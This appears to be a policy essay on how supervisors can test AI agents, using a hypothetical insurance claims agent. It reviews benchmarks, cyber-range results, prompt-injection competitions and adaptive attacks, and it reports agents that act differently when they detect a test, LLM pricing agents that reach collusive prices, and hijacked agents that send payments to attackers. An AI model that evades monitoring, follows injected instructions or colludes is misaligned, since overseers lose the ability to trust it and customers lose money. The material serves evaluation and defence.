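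On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all the models. That is discouraging for anyone planning to let an agent pay claims. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still get a good average. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent, with stricter ones for agents that act without human approval. Lowering the claims agent's €500 limit would be another way to meet a safety target, because each failure would cost less.

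The results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and a language model judged the safety violations. The tests included none of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the latest agents may do better. The design is still a good template for a supervisor, particularly the repeated runs and the reworded instructions.

### Faults in the tests

Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly on these tasks, and agents also appeared better at judging their own work, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right appear overconfident. A supervisor that relied on the original benchmark could have rejected a good agent or credited one for matching a wrong answer key.

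*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes a checklist covering task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied it to a benchmark for scientific agents. The benchmark's makers used pilot runs to find shortcuts that agents could take, then closed them off. They kept the final test data from the agent under test, used a second agent to calculate the scores, and used a third to search the trajectories for cheating. They also checked the third agent against human judgement. The main item missing was a comparison with human researchers. A supervisor could ask a provider to take the same precautions. For the claims agent, the human comparison should be easy because the insurer has employees who settle claims.

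The joint exercise prioritised method over results. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but contained a prompt injection, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. On average, the larger model passed about 46 per cent and the smaller one about 23 per cent. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99 per cent.

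Part of this apparently sharp fall in safety comes from agents' trouble using their tools. On some of the harmless tasks, an agent that could not work its tools counted as a failure, and in English about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in failed execution. The results come from a single run per model and language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46 per cent, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages mean little. Graders sometimes disagreed about what was safe, for instance whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. A supervisor would do better to score refusals, harmful actions and technical failures separately.

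AISI led the cybersecurity part of the third joint testing exercise, and the EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Two models tried 119 hacking challenges, normally ten times each. Of the 79 challenges in the easier set, one model solved 39 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did the same with 45. A single attempt at each challenge would not have revealed this inconsistency. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied, while rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference.

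Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened the performance of only one of the two models, and the full report and AISI's summary differ on which one. The models also encountered faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. AISI thinks those tasks could still be solved in other ways but accepts that the faults may have lowered the scores.

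### A cyber range with a misconfigured router

A fault in the environment can also make an agent look better than it is. For example, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes public hacking puzzles as too simple, unrealistic and poor at representing defensive monitoring. The institute had therefore begun to build its own cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that testers let an agent attack.

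AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path without help. The agent started on an attacker's machine with access to the network but no login for the company's systems. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agent had to recover the research network administrator's scrambled password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that neither of these OpenAI models failed in any run that went to the end, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had no successes.

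*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The headline's five hours presumably refer to a fast run, because Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Leaving out an interrupted run is fair if the agent played no part in the interruption, but testers should set the rule beforehand so that they cannot use it to drop bad results.

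By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is above 78 per cent. One genuine success would have been enough to show that the model has the ability at all, so the result is strong evidence of what it can do under the test conditions. However, 12 clean runs would be very weak evidence that a claims agent is safe.

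AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The range had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and one important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

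The setup error was in the range's router, which let the model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and so reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Because the models could skip that stage, the runs do not show whether they could have got past those machines. The comparison between models is probably more reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same faulty router to exploit and still made no progress.

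AISI disclosed the error, which lets readers adjust their conclusions. A supervisor should require providers to disclose such errors too, explain which way they skewed the result, and repeat the affected stage if the safety case depends on it. Reading a few trajectories from pilot runs would catch many such faults early. It could also prevent harm outside the test. OpenAI has described an incident in which a testing firm's misconfiguration let models reach the public internet.

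### How the computing budget changes scores

An agent's score also depends on how much computing the tester allows. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. In the joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. One model mostly wasted the extra tokens, even though it had hit the limit on about 81 per cent of the harder challenges it failed.

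Newer models make much better use of large token budgets, so a limit that was ample for one generation can be too low to measure what the next can do. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its ranges in spring 2026, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the standard limit in the joint exercise. Under the standard limit, AISI would almost certainly have recorded mostly failures and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

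Testers should therefore report the score at several token budgets, raising the budget until more tokens stop helping or the money runs out. Which budget matters depends on the use. For the claims agent, it is the amount the insurer will allow per claim, and a provider that tested with ten times as much would overstate the agent's reliability. For a dangerous ability, it is the most that a determined attacker might spend. A typical successful run costs $168, so cost is not much of a barrier.

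### Agents that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that an agent behaves in the test as it would at work. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow their instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. In the joint exercise, a model that had to invent an identity for a false government application called the task an "exercise" and urged responsible use of "such simulations". The graders found at least two such cases among one model's 156 English tasks and five among the other's. These counts are a minimum because they include only cases in which the model gave some sign of noticing the test.

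An agent that detects it is being tested can skew the result in either direction. It may behave unusually well because it expects someone to check, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also do something harmful because it believes nothing is real, as some agents in the joint exercise did while warning against doing the same in the real world. A tester cannot tell from the pass rate alone how much either effect has changed it.

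More test runs do not help if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the claims agent makes a mistake once in 1,000 claims when it recognises a test and once in 50 when it doesn't. If it recognises every test, 2,995 runs will produce about three mistakes and an estimate close to 1 in 1,000. Running 30,000 tests would make that estimate more precise, but the rate for real customers would still be 1 in 50. The confidence level accounts only for chance variation among test runs, not for differences between testing and use.

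Testers can make a test harder for an agent to recognise by using realistic tools and data. Names like "Test Customer 1", unusually tidy receipts and an empty claims history all reveal a test. A tester can also compare results on the same claims with and without such clues, but only for clues the tester has thought of. After launch, the supervisor can compare test scores with a sample of real decisions. None of these methods proves that an agent mistook a test for real work. Supervisors need better methods rather than more money for test runs. Until they have them, they should give a clean test record less weight than the statistics alone would justify.

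### From one workplace to another

An agent can also do worse in use than in testing because its surroundings are different. In Anthropic's first vending-machine trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. An improved version did well in Anthropic's offices, and those results were presumably accurate, but it did not do as well at the *Wall Street Journal*.

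The correction for repeated runs helps to explain why. Sales in one office share the same customers, habits and jokes, so a thousand of them are more like repeats of one task than a thousand separate tests. In that sense, Anthropic had tried the improved system in one setting, and the newspaper was the second. Nobody changed one thing at a time, so we can't tell from the trials which difference between the two settings mattered most.

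The tester should therefore try the claims agent on several groups of customers, in an ordinary week and in the week after a storm, and report the result for the worst setting as well as the average. Only the insurer knows its setting well enough to do all this, but the AI Act requires little of it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that even for high-risk systems, a deployer's only duties relevant to performance are monitoring and keeping logs. Requiring deployers to test an agent in their own setting before launch would fill that gap at modest cost. If the agent completed 299 independent runs on the insurer's own claims without a failure, that would show a failure rate below 1 in 100 for claims like those. At $5 a run, the test would cost about $1,500 before grading.

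## Testing agents against attackers and alongside other agents

Most claims in an ordinary reliability test come from customers who want an honest answer. An attacker looks for the rare receipt that the claims agent mishandles, then sends it again. The agent may also deal with other firms' agents, which react to what it does. Past claims are a poor guide to how the agent will perform in either situation, so the supervisor needs separate tests for each.

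### How prompt injection works

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI systems. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces prompt injection to the way agents receive information. A language model usually gets its developer's instructions and the material it has to read as one input, with no reliable boundary between them, so an agent can treat text inside a receipt as an instruction.

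A customer could also try to persuade the claims agent to make a payment by writing to it directly. Hidden instructions seem to be the bigger problem. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in spring 2025 in which attacks through material the agent read succeeded about 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for direct messages.

### Setting up a security test

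A later competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, shows the choices a tester has to make. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as checking email, when it read material containing the participant's text. The table compares the competition's choices with ones that might suit the claims agent.

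| Choice | The competition | The claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A marked part of one email, file or web page | The receipt and the description of the loss |
| What the attacker knows | The conversation so far and the exact action to trigger | Public policy terms in one test, the agent's full instructions in another |
| What counts as success | A harmful action, usually with a final message that hides it | Any payment that the policy does not justify |
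| How many attempts | Repeated attempts over about two weeks | As many as a fraudster could afford |
| Whether the attacker adapts | Yes, after seeing each response | Yes |

Concealment matters because users tend to read only an agent's final message. A supervisor should still count an attack as successful if it isn't concealed, since the insurer loses the money either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the final message. The published success rate for attacks on it was therefore 8.5 per cent, the highest in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5 per cent.

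Even 0.5 per cent is a concern, because participants found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They found at least one on Gemini in all 37. Newer models have replaced both. The researchers treat their rates as an upper limit for a single exchange, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. However, a real attacker could continue over several exchanges, which the competition did not allow.

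CAISI also recommends reporting each harmful action separately. A hijacked agent might send a harmless email to a stranger, or it might run a malicious program, which could do far more damage. For the claims agent, a wrong payment of €20 should not count the same as disclosing every customer's bank details.

### The effect of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to trick the claims agent has a 2 per cent chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, including the lowest and highest in the competition.

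| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A supervisor can also work backwards from a target. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5 per cent, the success rate per attempt must be below about 1 in 19,500. Confirming that would take about 58,000 independent attacks, all of them failures, by the same sample-size reasoning as for reliability. Few providers will run that many, and limiting the number of attempts may be cheaper. If the insurer sent a customer's claims to an employee after three suspicious ones, an attacker with a 2 per cent success rate per attempt would have only about a 6 per cent chance of getting through. An organised fraudster could get round the limit by using many policies, or by practising privately on the same model.

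### When attempts are not independent

CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each on an agent that ran a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate with 25 attempts would have been almost 100 per cent. Some tasks were evidently much harder for the attacker than others, even with repeated attempts.

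As with reliability, an average doesn't show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few scenarios. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of 50 and never in the others, the average would still be 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would be only 2 per cent instead of 64.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the cases in between with a beta distribution, a curve that describes how the success probability varies between targets. The average success probability is α/(α + β), where α and β are the distribution's two parameters. When the number of attempts n on one target is large, the chance that they all fail shrinks roughly in proportion to n<sup>−α</sup>. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, the average is again 2 per cent, but the chance of at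 least one success on a target is only about 22 per cent after 50 attempts and about 38 per cent after 500.

An agent with concentrated weaknesses can still be unsafe despite the lower figures, because an attacker who finds the one scenario in which it always fails can keep using that scenario until somebody notices. Testers should therefore report the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeded, along with the average attack success rate and the number of attempts per scenario.

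### Attackers who learn

Attempts also depend on each other when the attacker learns from failure. The best existing attack on the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11 per cent of the time. After CAISI's team and British colleagues tailored new attacks to the model, their best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase does not come from trying the same tasks more often. The attacks also worked in three simulated settings they were not designed for.

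*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using injections that a browser agent had met on real websites. Replayed unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker could make up to 64 attempts with each injection, revising it along the way, success rates rose to between 31 and 95 per cent. The extra attempts alone could explain some of this rise, since 64 independent attempts at the original rates would succeed at least once between 27 and 93 per cent of the time. Testers can separate the effect of revision from that of extra attempts by also replaying each unchanged injection 64 times.

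By autumn 2026, attacks left over from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used teams of AI agents as attackers that shared notes and could see each other's best results. An attack succeeded if the target made a tool call unrelated to its task, such as logging someone's vital signs while booking a tutor. Across 100 such scenarios, strong attackers could still reliably mislead models that had seemed robust. The researchers had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's finished products.

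Resistance fell considerably as the attacking agents became more capable. A security result can therefore go out of date as attackers get better models, even if the provider does not change its agent. EU law would not require a reassessment in that case, just as it would not after a move to new surroundings. Supervisors should put an expiry date on security tests and require new ones with current attackers.

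The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successes. The version trained on 7,132 successful attacks did worse against new attacks than the version trained on 4,282, with attackers hijacking it on 19 of 40 tasks compared with 11. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers partly blame repetition, since the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. A supervisor should ask how many different techniques a test included.

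### Testing the whole system

An agent could resist every attack by refusing any document that looked odd, but it would then be useless for paying claims. Each security test therefore needs a matching set of harmless material. Chen and colleagues paired every attacked web page with a clean copy and asked models to spot the injections. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score among the general models but wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of the clean pages. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed it when they met it during a task, so detection and resistance need separate scores.

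The most dependable protection may be a control outside the model. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 responses to a NIST consultation and found that several companies wanted at least one control that works by fixed rules. For example, the insurer's payment tool could refuse any transfer above €500, or to an account not named in the policy, whatever the model requested. A tester can check such a rule almost as thoroughly as ordinary software. The rule would not stop the agent from paying €400 to the right account for an invented loss, so the insurer would still need to test the model.

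### What respondents asked of government

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies and researchers about threats, defences, tests and where they wanted government help. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents thought that established cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and standards.

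According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. They also report that Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, asked for research on prompt injection and more realistic adversarial testing.

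Many respondents sell agents or security products, so their preference for voluntary guidance is unsurprising. Their agreement that existing tests are inadequate is more persuasive, because it does not make their products look good. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that even a voluntary NIST standard could become hard to avoid once courts, insurers and government buyers refer to it. A standard built around one company's design could then keep competitors out.

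### Agents that pass alone and fail together

NIST also asked which threats arise only when several agents interact. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, replied that a regulator certifying components one by one could approve a harmful system made of compliant agents. It considers such harm undetectable by monitoring each agent separately. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since a supervisor could combine the records of several agents and look for patterns, but no single agent's test result would reveal the harm.

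Errors can pass from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent in a seven-agent process like Allianz's made a mistake on 1 per cent of claims. If the mistakes were independent and no agent corrected another, about 7 per cent of claims would contain at least one. For example, if one agent wrongly reported a power cut, the next could correctly calculate the payment for an invalid claim. Testing each agent on correct inputs would not show whether later agents catch such errors, so a tester should insert wrong answers between agents and see which ones the later agents notice.

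A second agent can check the first, but it will catch less if the two share weaknesses. If 2 per cent of doctored receipts fool the claims agent and an independent checker misses 2 per cent of those, 1 in 2,500 doctored receipts gets through. If the checker has similar weaknesses and misses half of them, 1 in 100 gets through. The second case is realistic. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Buying the checker from a different AI company may therefore help less than the insurer expects.

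Feedback loops can arise even when every agent follows its instructions. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. The sellers' software apparently set one price at 0.9983 times the other, and the other at 1.270589 times the first. Each full round of repricing multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $35 book reaches $23.7 million, roughly where the price peaked, in 57 rounds. Either rule would have looked harmless in a test against a competitor with a fixed price.

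### Experiments in simulated markets

Price collusion is easier to study in a simulation than in a real market, because the researcher knows what the competitive price would be. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that sold similar products and repeatedly set prices. Each firm used a simple learning program that tried different prices, tracked the profits and increasingly chose prices that were profitable over time. The programs had access to past prices but could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

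The researchers measured collusion as (π − π<sub>N</sub>)/(π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>), where π is the average profit, π<sub>N</sub> the profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>M</sub> the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. The score is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. It was about 0.85 with two programs in the main experiment, about 0.64 with three and about 0.56 with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The temporary price war made undercutting unprofitable, and human cartels deter undercutting in the same way.

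These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take far too long in most real markets. Language models start with much more knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent received its own recent prices, sales and profits, its rival's prices, and notes it had written to itself. Neither had instructions to collude or any way to contact the other.

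The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level. The researchers instructed them to seek high long-term profit, and tested two versions of the wording. In one version, they added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. That version led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The agents' notes suggest that they avoided price cuts partly to prevent a price war. GPT-4 is an old model now, so the exact prices matter less than the effect of the wording. A supervisor reading either version would probably have found nothing to object to.

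Competition law mainly prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct between firms, and agents that reach high prices separately may leave no trace of either. A supervisor could adapt the first experiment to insurers' pricing agents by forcing one of them to cut its price. If the others respond with a short price war and then return to high prices, the authority has a reason to investigate, even though no agent has contacted another.

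*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a third experiment, from Microsoft Research, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for orders. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast response gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. Honest sellers in such a market would have a reason to compete on speed at the expense of quality, which a test of one buyer with one seller could not reveal. When the researchers added dishonest sellers that used prompt injection, some models sent all their payments to these sellers, while others resisted.

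### What simulations leave out

The result of a market simulation depends on how its designer decides customers respond to prices, how many competitors there are and what each agent knows. In real insurance markets, customers shop around at renewal, new companies enter, regulators change the rules and managers overrule the software. A simulation can show that two agents can collude and which instructions make collusion more likely, but it cannot measure how often agents collude in a real market.

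Running the simulation for longer, like repeating one test claim, adds little. The tester learns more by changing the agents, their instructions and the customers, but there are soon too many combinations to test them all. Ten insurers can form 45 pairs, and if each has three versions of its pricing agent, there are 59,049 possible combinations across the whole market. The tester therefore has to choose a sample, preferably one that includes the most widely used models and cases in which several insurers rely on the same model.

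An insurer could not run even that sample alone, because it has its own agent but not its competitors' instructions, data or payment limits, which they have good reasons to keep secret. It could build imitations of the other agents, but the GPT-4 experiment suggests that small differences in wording would change the outcome. Insurers that exchanged the real instructions to improve the test might also give each other the means to coordinate their prices.

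### Who should host shared tests

Several kinds of organisation already run parts of a shared test environment. Researchers at ETH Zurich developed AgentDojo, the free set of simulated workplaces that CAISI used for its hijacking tests. CAISI corrected faults in it, added more dangerous tasks and published the improvements. Open environments are cheap for small firms and easy for outsiders to check, but developers can train their agents on the published tasks, and attacks that don't change soon stop working.

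A private company can keep its attacks secret and pay skilled people to find new ones. Gray Swan's 2026 competition produced 8,648 successful attacks with a prize fund of only $40,000. Several of the AI companies whose models it tested also sponsored the competition or helped design it. Their involvement gave the organisers access and expertise, but a supervisor should not base a legal decision solely on a test that the tested firms helped pay for.

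The competition's rules for sharing data are a better example to follow than its funding. The organisers published the software for running the tests but withheld most of the attacks. Each AI company received the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download, while CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute received the full set. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own security measurements, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

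Public institutes are probably the best hosts for tests that supervisors rely on. They can hold several firms' secrets without competing with any of them, and they can keep a strong automated attacker under control. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers don't release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse, so outsiders can rarely repeat an old test on a new model. A public host could repeat its tests whenever a major model came out. It could hire private companies to run competitions and find new attacks, provided it set the scoring rules and controlled the data.

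Firms may hesitate to join. CEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, told NIST that unclear competition rules could deter rivals from working together on weaknesses in agents, and asked for a legal safe harbour. A public host would reduce the need for one because the firms would not have to share anything with each other. For example, insurers could submit sealed copies of their pricing agents, and the host could run them in a market of invented customers, change which agents compete and occasionally force an agent to cut its prices. Each insurer would receive only its own results, and the competition authority would receive all of them. The host should also test human price-setters in the same market, because they might keep prices above the competitive level too.

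## Testing agents in live use with the regulator present

In a live test, the claims agent handles real claims for a limited time while a regulator follows the results. In a laboratory, it is tested only on the receipts and customers that the tester has thought of. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run a programme of live tests, called AI Live Testing, since October 2025. The EU's AI Act has its own arrangements for live testing, with different legal effects.

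### What real customers add

Real customers send blurred photographs, dispute refusals and claim for things the test set didn't cover. Other systems react too. For example, the service that confirms power cuts may respond slowly on the day of a storm, when most claims arrive. Customers may also change their habits once they learn that the agent pays small claims within minutes.

The FCA asked firms and researchers about live testing before the testing began, and its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports the 67 responses. Respondents warned that a model can behave very differently in use than in validation, and that the data it receives can drift from its training data.

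Regulators have a further reason to test agents live. The OECD's *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* reports, as an early finding of the FCA programme, that agents can take too many different paths for anyone to test all the relevant ones beforehand. Firms often rely on human control instead, which the article describes as a limited way to verify everything an agent might do. A live test covers only a sample of the paths, those that customers actually trigger, so it measures everyday reliability well but can easily miss a rare disaster.

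### Sandboxes, real-world testing and AI Live Testing

These arrangements differ mainly in what the authority does and what the firm has at the end.

| Arrangement | What happens | What the authority does | What the firm gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act regulatory sandbox | A provider develops or tests a system under an agreed plan, sometimes with real users | Guides and supervises; can suspend the test | An exit report, and no AI Act fines if it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith |
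| AI Act real-world testing outside a sandbox | A provider tries a listed high-risk system on people who have consented | Approves the plan; can inspect without warning | Evidence from real use before the system goes on sale |
| FCA AI Live Testing | A financial firm deploys a nearly finished system with real customers | Reviews the firm's tests and results | Advice and possibly a waiver of some rules, but no approval |

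The original AI Act required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or with other states. In May 2026, the negotiators of the amending regulation agreed to postpone the deadline to 2 August 2027. The European Commission had also proposed that the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises.

Real-world testing outside a sandbox can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system decides. It is easy to disregard a recommended insurance premium, but much harder to recover money that an agent has already sent to a stranger. Requiring customers' consent protects them but makes the evidence somewhat less reliable, because those who agree to deal with an experimental agent may be more patient than those who refuse.

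The insurer could apply to test the claims agent in a sandbox. Because the agent is not high-risk, the real-world testing rules would not cover it, and the Act does not require any trial before it starts paying customers' claims.

In its *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), the FCA said it knew of no similar service elsewhere. The closest Asian work it mentioned was a set of standard technical tests from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The FCA's other services work differently. It can use its Regulatory Sandbox to test proposed rules as well as products, as it did with a group of firms that planned to issue stablecoins, according to *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026). Its Supercharged Sandbox offers computing power and artificial data for experiments at an earlier stage.

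### How a firm goes through the FCA programme

Entry is voluntary and competitive. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* call for a well-developed system that the firm plans to launch within months, and for evidence that the firm has identified the main risks. They require only "some" testing before a firm applies, down from the "effective" testing required in the 2025 proposal. An FCA panel then picks a mixture of large and small firms, but it can choose only among volunteers, and a firm with an error-prone agent has little reason to apply. Results from the programme will therefore probably look better than those of the industry as a whole.

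The test plan comes from two rounds of discussion. During discovery, the firm explains what the system is for, how it works, who is responsible for it and what could go wrong. During framework validation, the FCA and its contractor Advai, an AI testing company, judge whether the firm's tests and monitoring address those risks. Advai sees everything the firm gives the FCA, and its staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements.

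Safeguards depend on the case. In the proposal's example of an AI system for lending decisions, the firm could limit the number of loans, set up a "stop button" procedure and have people review the decisions. The firm also needs a way to address any harm to customers. The terms do not set minimum safeguards for all trials, such as a cap on losses or a deadline for compensation. A common minimum would be useful for agents that move money.

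In live testing, the firm runs the test, and the FCA evaluates the findings with the firm and "may ask" for monitoring information. The OECD article confirms that the FCA does no hands-on testing. If the claims agent took part, the FCA might therefore learn of its mistakes mainly from the insurer's own account. Letting the FCA choose a random sample of trajectories to review would improve this with little effort.

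Each group's live test lasts about six months, depending on how quickly enough data comes in. The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time, and a material change to the use being tested prompts a discussion about whether the firm can stay. Removing a firm from the programme does not switch off its agent. The FCA would need to use its ordinary powers to do that. Firms that finish do not receive a certificate.

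### Keeping a distance from the participants

Respondents wanted the programme kept separate from ordinary supervision, and a few asked for a safe harbour for firms that disclose failures. The OECD article describes the programme as "exploratory rather than supervisory". The separation probably makes firms more candid, but it leaves unclear what FCA staff should do when they learn that an agent is harming customers. A rule written in advance could keep technical lessons within the testing team but require the team to tell supervisors about any serious harm to customers.

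Working closely with firms for months can also make a regulator reluctant to find fault with them. The group of organisations involved is small. Advai, NatWest and Palindrome all responded to the consultation, then Advai became the contractor and the other two became participants. Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives firms in the Supercharged Sandbox access to its Claude models. None of this is improper, and the FCA needs outside expertise.

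The proposed measures of success worry me less for what they contain than for what they leave out.

The measures of success include the number of firms that test successfully and evidence of good outcomes for consumers. They don't include the number of faults found or launches called off, so the regulator has a reason to prefer successful tests.

### Two cohorts and few published results

The first cohort had seven firms: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) announced a second cohort of eight: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (again for Scottish Widows), Palindrome and UBS. The second cohort's projects include agentic payments, money laundering checks and credit score insights for consumers. Its tests are due to finish by the end of 2026.

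That makes 14 different firms. Even if none of them had a serious incident, the true rate among similar firms could still be as high as 19 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for test runs. That calculation also assumes a random sample, but these firms volunteered. The programme can reveal problems and improve test methods, but it is far too small to show how often agents in finance go wrong.

The FCA first planned to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing in spring 2026, then at the end of the year. The programme's web page, *FS25/5* (2025), now gives the first quarter of 2027. The FCA has already published some lessons in *AI in financial services* (2026), its October guidance, which includes examples of good and poor practice from AI Live Testing and other work with firms. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare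 their own uses of AI with the examples.

Confidentiality will limit what the evaluation can disclose. Respondents repeatedly asked the FCA to publicise success stories, including anonymised case studies, but other firms would learn at least as much from anonymised failures. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since a sandbox's exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* recommends that policymakers use sandboxes and testbeds to gather evidence before writing prescriptive rules, which is sensible if the evidence also reaches people who did not take part in the tests.

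### What the FCA expects of agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments.

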